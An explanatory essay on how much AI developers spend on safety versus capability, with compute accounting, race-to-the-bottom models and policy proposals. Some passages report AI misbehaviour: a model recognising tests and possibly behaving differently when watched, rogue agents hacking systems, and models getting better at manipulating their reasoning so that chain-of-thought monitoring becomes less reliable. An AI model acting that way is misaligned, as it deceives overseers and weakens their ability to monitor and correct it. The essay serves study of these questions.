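# How much AI developers should invest in safety, and whether safety should be built in from the start

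## What counts as safety work and how a developer divides its resources

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) do two broad kinds of research. Capability research aims to make AI models do more, or do it better or more cheaply. Safety research aims to make models less likely to cause harm, whether through misuse or through the models' own behavior. Companies also run safeguards, which are protections on a particular model or product, such as filters, monitoring, access limits and security. Both kinds of research and the safeguards draw on the same computing power, staff and money. People inside and outside the industry disagree about whether safety gets too little of these resources, and about whether developers should design safety in from the start or add it as problems appear.

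The argument mostly concerns frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current level of capability, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Their budgets have grown very quickly. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks the industry.)

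### From data to monitoring

To build a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, a developer first gathers text, including web pages, books and computer code. It removes duplicates and junk, and often has older models write extra material, known as synthetic data. Nearly all of this is capability work, because better data makes the model more capable. Safety work at this stage mostly consists of leaving out dangerous material, such as detailed instructions for growing a pathogen.

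The next step is pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. A program feeds the model fragments of text, has it predict what follows, and adjusts its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make its predictions slightly better. Capability researchers choose the model's size, design and mix of data beforehand, largely by running smaller trials. Safety researchers can test partly trained copies and protect the weights from theft, but by then the choice of data has determined much of what the model will know.

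A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or refuse requests. Post-training, the later training that shapes how the model behaves, teaches it to do both, and this is the stage where safety work is hardest to separate from capabilities work. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* describes post-training as a stage that can improve a model's reasoning or prevent it from answering malicious requests. The same engineers may use the same software to reward correct proofs and polite refusals.

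Then the developer tests the model. Capability tests show whether it beats its predecessor, while safety tests look for dangerous skills and bad conduct. As Rodriguez recounts in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), OpenAI found that its model Astra was extremely good at hacking, and it paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more safety tests. Around half the time, Astra recognised that it was being tested, which makes its good behaviour during tests hard to interpret. OpenAI released Astra even though the testers had told the company that they could not determine whether it was safe.

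When releasing a model, a developer decides who may use it, what to charge and which filters to apply. Capability staff work on making the model faster and cheaper to run, and safety staff set up the safeguards. After release, smaller models called classifiers check the traffic for misuse. Developers may also train later models on some of that traffic, so this last stage can improve capabilities too.

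Monitoring also covers AI use inside the company. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic's work on next-generation AI* reported that software screened every action before an agent carried it out and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month.

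### Three uses for the same chips

A frontier developer uses compute, the computing power of AI chips, mainly for capability research, safety research and serving customers, which means running finished models to answer their requests. Research compute is the compute used for capability and safety research together.

These uses compete because they draw on one pool. In its IPO filing, Anthropic described its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and wrote that customer demand had consistently exceeded what it had available, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The article adds that the company buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. The pool is therefore close to fixed in any given month, although the company can rent extra compute at short notice, usually at a higher price per unit. In an earlier draft of the filing,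 Anthropic stated that safety research competes with model development for finite compute, money and skilled researchers, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure. Tom's Hardware estimates that serving paying customers took at most 27% of this, free access to Claude at most another 7%, and training, research and internal use at least 66%. A year earlier, the share for paying customers had been as high as 44%, so the division can change a lot within a year.

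Over several years the rivalry for compute is less simple, because revenue from customers pays for the next order of chips. But developers would rather not let the share of compute that goes to customers keep rising. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*, argues that a company spending most of its compute on customers is in effect declaring that AI progress has stalled and that it has become a cloud provider. He says the revenue is meant to persuade investors to fund bigger models. If he is right, a safety team asking for more compute has to compete with two strong rivals inside the company, serving customers, which brings in money now, and building bigger models, which investors are funding.

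### Compute beside staff, and experiments beside final runs

Staff are the other obvious cost, though a smaller one than the salaries in the news might suggest. Epoch AI has broken down the spending of Anthropic and two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, the three companies for which it could find figures. The percentages below are shares of each company's total expenses.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
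|---|---|---|---|
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Research compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for serving customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including all other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | (included with staff) | 27% | 15% |

At all three companies, compute cost more than everything else combined. The Chinese figures come from prospectuses, whereas Epoch based the Anthropic column on press reports of the company's projections and calls it somewhat speculative. Anthropic's draft filing later gave better numbers for 2025: $7.33 billion of compute, and an operating loss of $8.06 billion on revenue of about $4.6 billion. Those figures imply operating expenses of nearly $12.7 billion, of which compute was about 58%, compared with 70% in Epoch's estimate.

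The training run that produces a released model accounts for a small share of research compute spending. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that final runs, including both pretraining and post-training, made up 9.6% of this spending for OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai. The rest went on experiments at various scales, synthetic data, testing ideas before committing to a full run, and models that were never released. The estimates cover only three companies and have wide error bars. They also measure dollars rather than calculations performed, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than large, well-tuned runs, so the final runs' share of calculations is probably higher. Even so, all three estimates are well below half, although the companies differ enormously in size.

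Safety research therefore competes for chips mainly with the many other experiments waiting to run. How large its compute use looks depends heavily on whether it is compared with those experiments or with the single training run that produces the released model.

### Working out a safety share

A safety share is the fraction of a total that goes to safety. The total can be research compute, all compute, staff, money or published papers, and a share means little unless the total is stated.

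Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and uses 45 to serve customers, 50 for capability research and 5 for safety research, a split also used in an economic model of safety spending. Safety then receives 5% of all compute, or about 9% of the 55 units used for research. Both figures are correct, but a critic would probably cite the first and the developer's press officer the second. The developer could also make safety's share look larger by comparing it with final training runs. If those runs take a tenth of research compute, as they roughly did at OpenAI in 2024, they use 5.5 units, and the developer could truthfully say that it uses nearly as much compute on safety as on training the models it releases.

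Safety's share of publications is also hard to compare across companies. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a language model to classify publications from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, by title, as safety, capabilities or something else. It cautions against reading much into the gap between Google DeepMind and the other two, because the comparison sets entries in an index of papers against posts on a company's front page.

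Recent proposals usually measure safety investment as a share of compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes compute allocation as one of three figures that the public should be able to follow. In the first reading, for one July week, 6% of research compute went to safety. Anthropic's definition of safety work included alignment (getting models to act as people intend), interpretability (finding out what goes on inside a model) and evaluation. According to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026), the company cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than training very large models. A developer could therefore devote a much larger share of its staff than of its compute to safety.

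### Three borderline cases

The numerator, the resources spent on safety, is no easier to measure than the denominator. Someone has to decide which work counts as safety, and a good deal of work could reasonably be counted or left out.

Training a model to follow instructions is the best-known example of work that could reasonably be counted as either safety or product development. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and further training pushes the model toward the kind they prefer. Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, helped invent the method while at OpenAI. It can be called safety work because it makes a model more likely to do what its user wants and to decline what its developer forbids. It also turned a text predictor into a product people would pay for. The podcast host Rob Wiblin calls it "a key technique that made ChatGPT possible"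 in his introduction to Christiano's lectures in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026).

Security for model weights is a second case. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its safeguards, so theft endangers the public. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, suggests that lawmakers could require companies to secure their weights before they train anything more powerful. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* reported that Anthropic delayed training a new model over security concerns. But a company with no interest in public safety would guard its weights too, since they are the product. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* lists stolen weights and secrets among the ways Chinese developers stay only six or seven months behind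 American ones. Patel says developers cannot use the cheapest rented chips, partly because they need to protect weights and customer data and partly because they need scale. Google reportedly pays about twice the spot price for capacity it rents from SpaceX. It is hard to see how anyone could tell how much of that premium is safety spending, even after reading the contract.

The third is reliability testing. A developer might measure how often its coding agent deletes the wrong files. This test protects users, but it also helps capability researchers identify the better version of the agent and helps the sales team. Anthropic lists evaluation as safety work. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), which proposes that companies publish audited accounts of their compute, instead places evaluations under a company's internal use of its models and then divides that use by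 whether it significantly advances capabilities.

Counting rules settle such cases by convention. In its July figures, Anthropic counted compute as capability if it advanced safety and capability equally, and called the result conservative for that reason. Dean and Larsen use a stricter rule, under which compute with any positive effect on capabilities is capability compute, even if it also helps safety, though they admit to many edge cases and no crisp definition. A project that mostly benefits safety but modestly improves capability would count as capability under their rule and could count as safety under Anthropic's. Dean and Larsen want a measure that a company could not use to hide capability research during an agreed slowdown. Their rule probably undercounts safety work when used to judge how much a company cares about safety.

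How work is classified can greatly change the measured safety share. If 5 of the 50 capability units in the example went to instruction-following and reliability tests, counting them as safety work would raise the safety share of research compute from 9% to 18% without any change in how the compute was used. Safeguards raise a similar problem. In Dean and Larsen's hypothetical disclosure, research with minimal capability effects takes 4% of all compute and the classifiers that monitor for misuse take another 4%, so including the classifiers would double the figure.

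### How much, and when

The first dispute is over what share of a developer's resources should go to safety. The second is over when developers should start to address it. Safety by design makes safety a requirement from the first design decisions, so that it shapes the system itself. The alternative relies more on retrofits, which are measures added to an existing system, and often on iterative deployment, which means releasing systems in steps and improving the safeguards based on what developers learn from their use.

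How much a developer spends on safety and whether it builds safety in from the start are separate questions. A developer could filter dangerous material from its data before pretraining, which is safety by design, and spend very little on safety overall. Another could leave safety until after training, then devote a large part of its budget to monitoring and repair. Karnofsky (2024) gives a mixed answer in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*. He wants heavy investment in research on AI's risks and how to reduce them. Because he thinks this research could easily take decades to mature, he also wants companies to adopt rough risk management practices early and revise them as they learn, much as they release and revise products.

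Evidence on one question can still bear on the other. If early safety work prevents the same harm for less compute than late repairs do, a developer can reach a given level of safety with a smaller share of its compute by starting early. If nobody can tell in advance which problems a model will have, money spent at the design stage may go to the wrong ones, which is a reason to keep much of a large safety budget in reserve until the model is in use.

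## The case that safety is underfunded

Anthropic's figure of 6% of research compute for safety doesn't by itself show whether that share is too low, about right or too high, so people who think safety gets too little usually argue from incentives. They say a company deciding for itself will stop spending on safety well before the public would want it to, even if careful people run the company.

### Harm that falls on other people

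Suppose a developer could spend $1 billion on a safety project that would cut the chance of a $1 trillion loss by half a percentage point. The expected saving is 0.005 × $1 trillion, or $5 billion, so society would gain $4 billion on average. But if the developer would bear only 2% of the loss, through damages, lost sales and a fall in the value of its business, its own expected saving is $0.1 billion, and a board that looked only at the company's accounts would turn the project down.

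Economists use the term "externality" for a harm that falls on people other than the decision-maker. If a measure lowers the probability of a loss *L* by Δp, society gains Δp × *L*, but a developer that would bear a fraction *f* of the loss gains only *f* × Δp × *L*. At *f* = 2%, the developer will pay only for projects whose benefit to society is at least 50 times their cost. The developer would break even on the project above only if it bore 20% of the loss.

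*Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, compares AI developers to manufacturers that release waste into rivers to cut costs. The comparison fits only some harms, because the developer's share of the cost varies enormously. When a coding agent deletes a customer's files, the customer complains, asks for a refund and may leave, so the developer probably bears much of the cost. When a stranger uses a model to help build a biological weapon, nearly all of the cost falls on people who never dealt with the developer. If the argument is right, safety is underfunded mainly where the harm is large and the victims are not the developer's customers.

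### Findings that rivals can copy

Safety findings are also easy to copy. If one developer discovers how to detect a model that hides its intentions and publishes the method, its rivals can use it with little effort beyond reading the paper. Such a finding is a public good because many people benefit from it, including those who did not pay for it. In October 2023, scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS, 2023) described AI safety as "a global public good" and called for both public and private investment in it.

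Free-riding can block even projects that would save the industry more than they cost. Suppose five developers would each bear 2% of the trillion-dollar loss, and a project with the same half-point benefit costs only $0.3 billion. None of them would fund it alone, since each gains only $0.1 billion. If all five split the cost, each would pay $0.06 billion and come out ahead. But a developer that lets the other four pay still gains $0.1 billion, and if all five reason this way, the project never happens. At the original price of $1 billion, even a fully cooperative industry would decline because its joint gain would be only $0.5 billion, so only a government or a charity would have a reason to pay.

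A developer can keep a safety finding secret, which protects its advantage but leaves its rivals' models less safe. Some safety work, such as training on human feedback, pays for itself in sales. Underfunding should therefore be worst in work that does little for the current product, such as basic research on how models come to have goals, or tests for dangers that no customer has encountered yet.

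### A race with two teams

Competition could make developers neglect safety even if they bore the full cost of a disaster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how this could happen, using a simple model of several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI.

Each team has a capability, set at random between 0 and a maximum µ. Each team then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, since precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

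A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of safety levels at which no team could do better by changing only its own.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, with a maximum of µ = 1 and full enmity, and each team knows both capabilities. If both chose complete safety, the stronger team would win with a score of −0.1 against −0.4, and there would be no disaster. But the weaker team could then cut its safety to 0.65, raising its score to −0.05. It would win with a 65% chance of avoiding disaster, instead of getting nothing. The stronger team would have to cut its own safety in reply, and the weaker team would cut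 again, until the weaker team had no safety left to cut. The weaker team's score is then 0.6, so the stronger team can stay ahead with a safety level of 0.3, the size of its lead, and it wins with a 70% chance of disaster.

Lowering enmity to *e* = 0.5 lets the stronger team maintain a safety level of 0.6 (its lead divided by the enmity, 0.3 / 0.5), which reduces the chance of disaster to 40%. To beat it, the weaker team would have to drop its own safety to 0.3, giving it an expected value of 0.3. It gets the same by staying safe and letting its rival try, because it values the rival's success half as much as its own, and a 60% chance of that success is also worth 0.3.

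The risk also depends on what the teams know. If they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each of *n* teams has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by about ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, where *s* is the common safety level. The cut also adds a disaster risk of ε in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The expected gain and loss balance when *s* = µ/(*en*), with a ceiling of 1. For the two teams above, that is a safety level of 0.5 and a 50% chance of disaster. If each team knows only its own capability, two fully hostile teams each set safety at half their capability in equilibrium, so the stronger team chooses 0.45 and the chance of disaster is 55%.

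Those figures are for one pair of capabilities. With µ = 1, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give the following chances of disaster, averaged over all possible draws.

| Teams and enmity | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
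| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity between teams always raises the risk of disaster, and adding teams usually does too. But adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than precautions. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more competitors. For example, when enmity (*e*) is 0.5 and the importance of capability relative to precautions (µ) is 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1%. A higher µ reduces the risk in every case, because cutting corners helps a team less.

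The result about information is the least secure. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) cites later work by Emery-Xu and others which found that making capabilities public usually reduces risk, except in highly rivalrous races where cutting corners almost guarantees victory. The percentages should not be taken as forecasts either, because they depend on there being a single finish line, a prize that only one team can win, and a loss of exactly one point of capability for each point of safety. Real developers sell competing products to overlapping customers for years, and some precautions require them to give up very little. The model does show that competition can lead teams to create a high chance of disaster, even when they dread one and would lose everything in it.

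### What cheaper compute does

In the race model a team chooses its level of safety directly, but real developers have to produce it, largely with the same chips that they use to improve performance. In Jensen and colleagues' model, each firm buys compute at a given price and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning is its share of the total performance of all firms, so the leading firm is the most likely to win but can still lose. In their base case any firm can cause a disaster, whether or not it wins.

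Two equations describe what the compute buys:

performance = B × (performance compute)^β

odds of avoiding a disaster = A × (safety compute)^α ÷ (performance)^θ

A and B are constants, and α and β measure how well safety and performance respond to extra compute. The key quantity, θ, measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance rises.

If a firm doubles its compute and keeps the same split, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and the odds start at 4 to 1, an 80% chance of safety. If θ is 0.5, the odds rise to about 4.8 to 1, or 83%. If θ is 2, they fall to about 2.8 to 1, or 74%, even though the firm now spends twice as much on safety.

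Jensen and colleagues' main result follows from this. When firms are identical, a higher price of compute makes a disaster less likely if θ is greater than α/β, and more likely if θ is smaller. When danger grows quickly with performance, expensive compute slows the firms down and leaves them with systems that are easier to make safe.

Their equations imply that identical firms give safety a smaller share of compute when they are safer, because extra safety compute then reduces the risk of disaster by less. For instance, with α = β = 0.5, θ = 2 and a loss from disaster equal to the gain from winning, a roughly fivefold rise in the price of compute improves each firm's odds of avoiding disaster from 14 to 1 to 17 to 1, while safety's share of compute falls from 67% to 50%.

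Subsidies also have mixed effects. If a government gives one firm compute so cheaply that its rivals can no longer compete, that firm can both win and be very safe. This assumes a fixed prize, so that the firm gains nothing from more performance once it is sure of winning. A smaller subsidy can backfire, even if it goes to a firm somewhat more worried about safety than its rivals, because the rivals may cut corners to keep up.

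Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model numerically at many chosen values, without a general proof. They also had little evidence on how safety responds to compute, and therefore on whether θ is above or below α/β in practice. The model therefore gives good reason to think that competing firms may spend too little on safety, but it doesn't show how large the shortfall is. It also gives reason to doubt that richer developers will automatically be safer.

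### Where the figure of one third comes from

The best-known demand for more safety funding comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; revised version published in *Science*, May 2024). It calls on major technology companies and public funders to give at least one third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use.

They give several reasons for a large increase. They estimate that only 1 to 3% of AI publications concern safety. They expect many safety problems to persist even as developers train bigger and better models, but think more research may well make progress because few people have worked on these problems. They also argue that being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too early. These are reasonable grounds for spending more, though the publication figure covers the whole field, including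 universities, and is weak evidence of what any one company spends on safety.

None of this explains why the share should be one third. The only basis they give for that figure is that it would be "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities". That comparison needs some interpretation, because if safety got a third and capability research got the rest, capability research would receive twice as much. The two would be equal only if another third went to work that was neither.

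The first version of the paper came out on October 24, 2023. A week later IDAIS published a statement with the same figure, asking leading developers to commit at least one third of their AI research and development to safety, and governments to fund academic and non-profit research in at least the same proportion. The two documents are not independent support for the figure. Bengio, Russell, Yao, Song and Hadfield all signed the paper, and *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technology, lists them among the participants in the October 18–20 meeting behind the statement. Neither document includes a calculation, and TIME reported at the time that the paper's recommendations "do not break new ground" and reflected a consensus among policy researchers worried about extreme risks.

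One third is best read as a judgment that safety should be a main activity of an AI company, expressed as a memorable round number. It could still be right, but defending it over a fifth or a half would require estimates of what the extra spending buys, and economists have only recently begun to calculate those.

The total to which the one-third figure applies has also changed. The paper asked for a third of the research budget, but in an April 2025 interview with CBS News, Hinton asked for "like a third" of companies' computing power. The developer in the earlier example has 100 units of compute and uses 55 for research, so a third of its research compute is about 18 units and a third of all its compute is about 33. It uses 5 for safety. CBS News asked the companies how much of their compute went to safety research, and none gave a number.

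### Minimum shares of compute

More recent proposals would make a minimum share compulsory. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. Shortly afterwards, *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, set out several ways to pace this research within the United States.

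Under one of its options, companies would use at least, say, 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, and would publish the code and results of that research with limited exceptions. They could meet the safety minimum by donating compute to outside non-profits. The group suggests starting the safety minimum as low as 5%, a level at which little would be lost even if companies in effect spent all of it on capability research, and raising it once the rules seem to produce real safety progress. It also recommends a pilot with a minimum of 5 to 20%.

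The publication requirement mainly makes the rule enforceable, since regulators would find it hard to tell safety research from capability research. A company that used its safety allocation to improve its models would pay for all of the compute and then have to share the results with every competitor, so it would have little reason to try. The rule also deals with the copying problem, but only because it includes a compulsory minimum. A duty to publish without a duty to spend would give each company another reason to wait for its rivals to do the research. AI Futures Project acknowledges that a company may avoid using its real production code in safety experiments it has to publish, and the experiments may then reveal less about the models that people use.

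A minimum of 25% can require more compute for safety than one third would, because it applies to all compute. If customers get 70% and safety 25%, 5% remains for capability research, and safety receives five sixths of research compute. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) starts from the same split as the 100-unit example, with half of all compute in capability research. Moving to the 70% and 25% minimums would give customers more compute and cut capability research by nine tenths. The proposal is therefore at least as much a plan to slow capability research as a plan to fund safety, and a person could support one aim without the other.

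More modest increases also have to take compute from someone. Gan mentions both the one-third demand and OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% of the compute it had secured to date, and compares taking compute from customers with taking it from capability research. An extra unit of safety compute does the same direct good wherever it comes from. Slowing capability research also gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability arrives, but it leaves the world exposed to each level for longer and delays the benefits of better models for customers. The choice depends largely on how much of the compute freed at the end of the race could go to customers. If most of it could, delay would sacrifice a lot, and taking the compute from customers would sacrifice less.

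### What European rules require

Governments have so far asked for much less than this. The closest thing to a legal duty on safety resources is in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European AI Office published in final form in July 2025. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) describes the Code as a voluntary tool that helps companies show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies only to providers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models.

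A company that signs the chapter must assign responsibility for these risks at several levels, from the board down to operational teams. It must also give those people the resources they need, which ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists as staff, money, access to information and knowledge, and computing resources. Computing resources matter because a risk team can't properly test a frontier model without them.

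However, the Code doesn't set a percentage. It requires companies to provide appropriate resources, and what is appropriate depends on how much risk a company has to remove. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out that providers decide for themselves what level of risk is acceptable, although they have to set it in advance and are supposed to hold back a model that exceeds it. A company that bears 2% of a possible loss may well accept more risk than the people who bear the other 98% would, and it then needs only enough resources to meet its own limit. The Code therefore doesn't remove the externality, though it can stop a company from naming a risk team and giving it too little compute.

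### Whether liability, reputation and customers are enough

Defenders of the present arrangement can reply that companies already pay for the harm they do, because victims sue, the press reports accidents, and customers go elsewhere. If these pressures are strong, the 2% in the opening example is much too low.

Developers probably do have strong market incentives to prevent many harms. Jensen and colleagues note that consumers are unlikely to buy self-driving cars unless they are both safe and capable, so in such a market investing in safety does little or nothing to make a firm less competitive. The same should hold for a coding agent that might delete files or a customer-service model that might leak personal data. For this reason, Bengio and colleagues want to extend legal liability to harms that developers could reasonably foresee and prevent, including harms that foreseeably follow from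 releasing powerful systems whose behavior they cannot predict.

Liability would help in a race too. In the earlier example, two hostile teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. If whoever causes a disaster must also pay damages equal to the value of winning, a team that wins with a safety level below 0.5 can expect to lose more than it gains, so the weaker team will not go below 0.5. The stronger team can then win with a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls from 70% to 20%.

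But this works only if the winner can pay. A company with $100 billion left after a disaster can cover at most a tenth of a $1 trillion loss, however strict the law. Its expected saving from the $1 billion safety project is at most $0.5 billion, so it still declines to fund the project. A high stock-market value does not help much, because it rests on future profits that a disaster of this size would probably wipe out.

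Courts also need a victim who can show whose model did the damage, which is difficult if an attacker used several models or if the harm is a slow loss of trust in what people read. Courts can act only after the harm is done, and they may never get the chance if humans permanently lose control of AI. For this reason, AI Futures Project argues that risk assessments have to look forward when a single failure is irreversible.

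Customers do not press a developer to prevent harms that customers neither suffer nor notice. Someone planning a cyberattack would prefer a model with fewer safeguards. Customers also do not see most of what happens inside a developer, where thousands of agents may be working on the next model. An accident damages a developer's reputation only if it becomes public and people blame the right company, and by then the company may have earned years of revenue from the risk it took.

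Unlike river pollution, a catastrophe would also harm executives and their families, which favors the companies' defenders. *Against racing to AGI*, by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), builds on this point. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work.) They first set out how advocates of racing see the choice between two rivals. Each gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while one that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 instead of 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject these payoffs because racing also raises the risk of catastrophe for the winner. They argue that racing is in nobody's interest, and that a developer or government that understood the danger would want to cooperate out of self-interest alone. But they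 concede that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race. Fear of a catastrophe will therefore restrain a developer only as far as it trusts its rivals to hold back too.

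## The case against judging safety by its share of spending

A person can accept that companies bear only part of the harm they may cause and still doubt that the share of spending devoted to safety measures the problem. Developers say that outsiders miss much of their safety work. Others think that a lack of skilled staff or time limits progress more than a lack of money does, and leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI now argue that extra spending won't be enough unless capability research slows down. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, rejects the worst fears about AI. These critics don't hold a single position, and some want far more done about safety than a higher share would require.

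### Safety work outside the safety team

A business intelligence firm estimated that Anthropic had 119 safety staff. Anthropic replied that many more of its people spend their days reducing AI risks, and that all its key teams work on safety, which is "not siloed into one function." OpenAI and Google DeepMind also said the firm's estimates were too low, according to a Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint.

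The claim is plausible because the engineer who removes pathogen instructions from training data may well belong to the data team, and the one who restricts network access to the infrastructure team. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, also reports that Anthropic shifted about 150 product engineers to security work from April 2026. An outsider reading job titles and online profiles could easily miss such engineers.

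But all three companies declined to give their own numbers, so outsiders can't check how much the estimates miss. Safety work in other teams also explains a low headcount better than a low share of compute. In Anthropic's 6% figure, compute is classified by what the work advances, whichever team runs it, so safety experiments in other departments should already be included unless they help capability at least as much.

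Safety work may also be set aside when a deadline approaches. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team and quit in February 2026, described constant "pressures to set aside what matters most" in his farewell note. If the head of a dedicated team felt that pressure, engineers whose managers answer for launch dates probably feel more of it. A developer that relies on these engineers for safety work could at least report how many of their hours go to it.

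### What the market already pays for

Huang told a Salesforce conference in September 2026 that market forces already pressure companies not to release products they don't trust, and that companies don't have to choose between speed and safety, according to Infobae's *No necesitamos nuevas leyes ni nuevas regulaciones* (2026). His own company, Nvidia, is a good example. Huang says it puts about 80% of its effort into verification (checking that a design works) and 20% into the design itself, as Dina reports in *Don't ship the product* (2026). Customers who spend billions on chips expect them to calculate correctly, but hardly any of this checking would count as safety research.

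AI developers do poorly in this comparison, though. Huang says most of them put 80% into capability. He expects this balance to reverse and thinks the compute used for evaluation could grow tenfold. He may believe that customers will demand this as they give AI agents riskier work, but by his own account the market hasn't produced it yet. Markets can also fail to deliver basic reliability. Infobae mentions the 2024 fault at CrowdStrike, a computer security company, that halted thousands of flights even though its customers were paying for protection.

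Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes a different market pressure, which works through hiring. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that once a few candidates do this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls the wider effect a "Race to the Top" and thinks people underestimate it.

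If he is right, one company's safety work can raise standards at several others, and its own budget understates the benefit. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the hiring effect but suspects that some candidates mention a practice mainly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic, which would lead rivals to overestimate the practice's importance. He adds that Anthropic has to stay near the front to have this influence, and so pushes its rivals to build more powerful AI faster. He considers even the best safety standards in this race woefully inadequate. Even if the hiring effect is real, it may not justify the extra speed.

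### How safety and capability research overlap

Safety researchers often can't study a danger until a model is capable enough to show it. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing down to fix the models of 2023 would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Those models could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception.

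In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), describes progress on alignment and monitoring as "very intertwined with general AI progress". OpenAI's main bet for checking its models is chain-of-thought monitoring, which looks for bad intentions in the working that a reasoning model writes out before it answers. OpenAI rewards good results but tries to leave the working ungraded, so that training doesn't directly reward the model for hiding bad intentions there. No developer could have bought this tool before reasoning models existed, however large its safety budget.

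Yet the decline of this same tool is a reason not to leave safety to capability research. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on it less and less, for three reasons. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and OpenAI often has to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and improved pretraining lets them do more without writing anything out. Capability research made the tool possible but is now making it less useful, so someone has to pay for a replacement.

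Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how closely scores on safety benchmarks, the standard tests of safety, follow general capability. They combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score per model. They weighted the tests so that this score captured as much of the difference between models as possible, which was about 71%. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the exact reverse of the other.

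| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on supervising very capable models) | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral norms | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% | 79.8% |
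| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups of people alike in decisions | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful and power-seeking play in text games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
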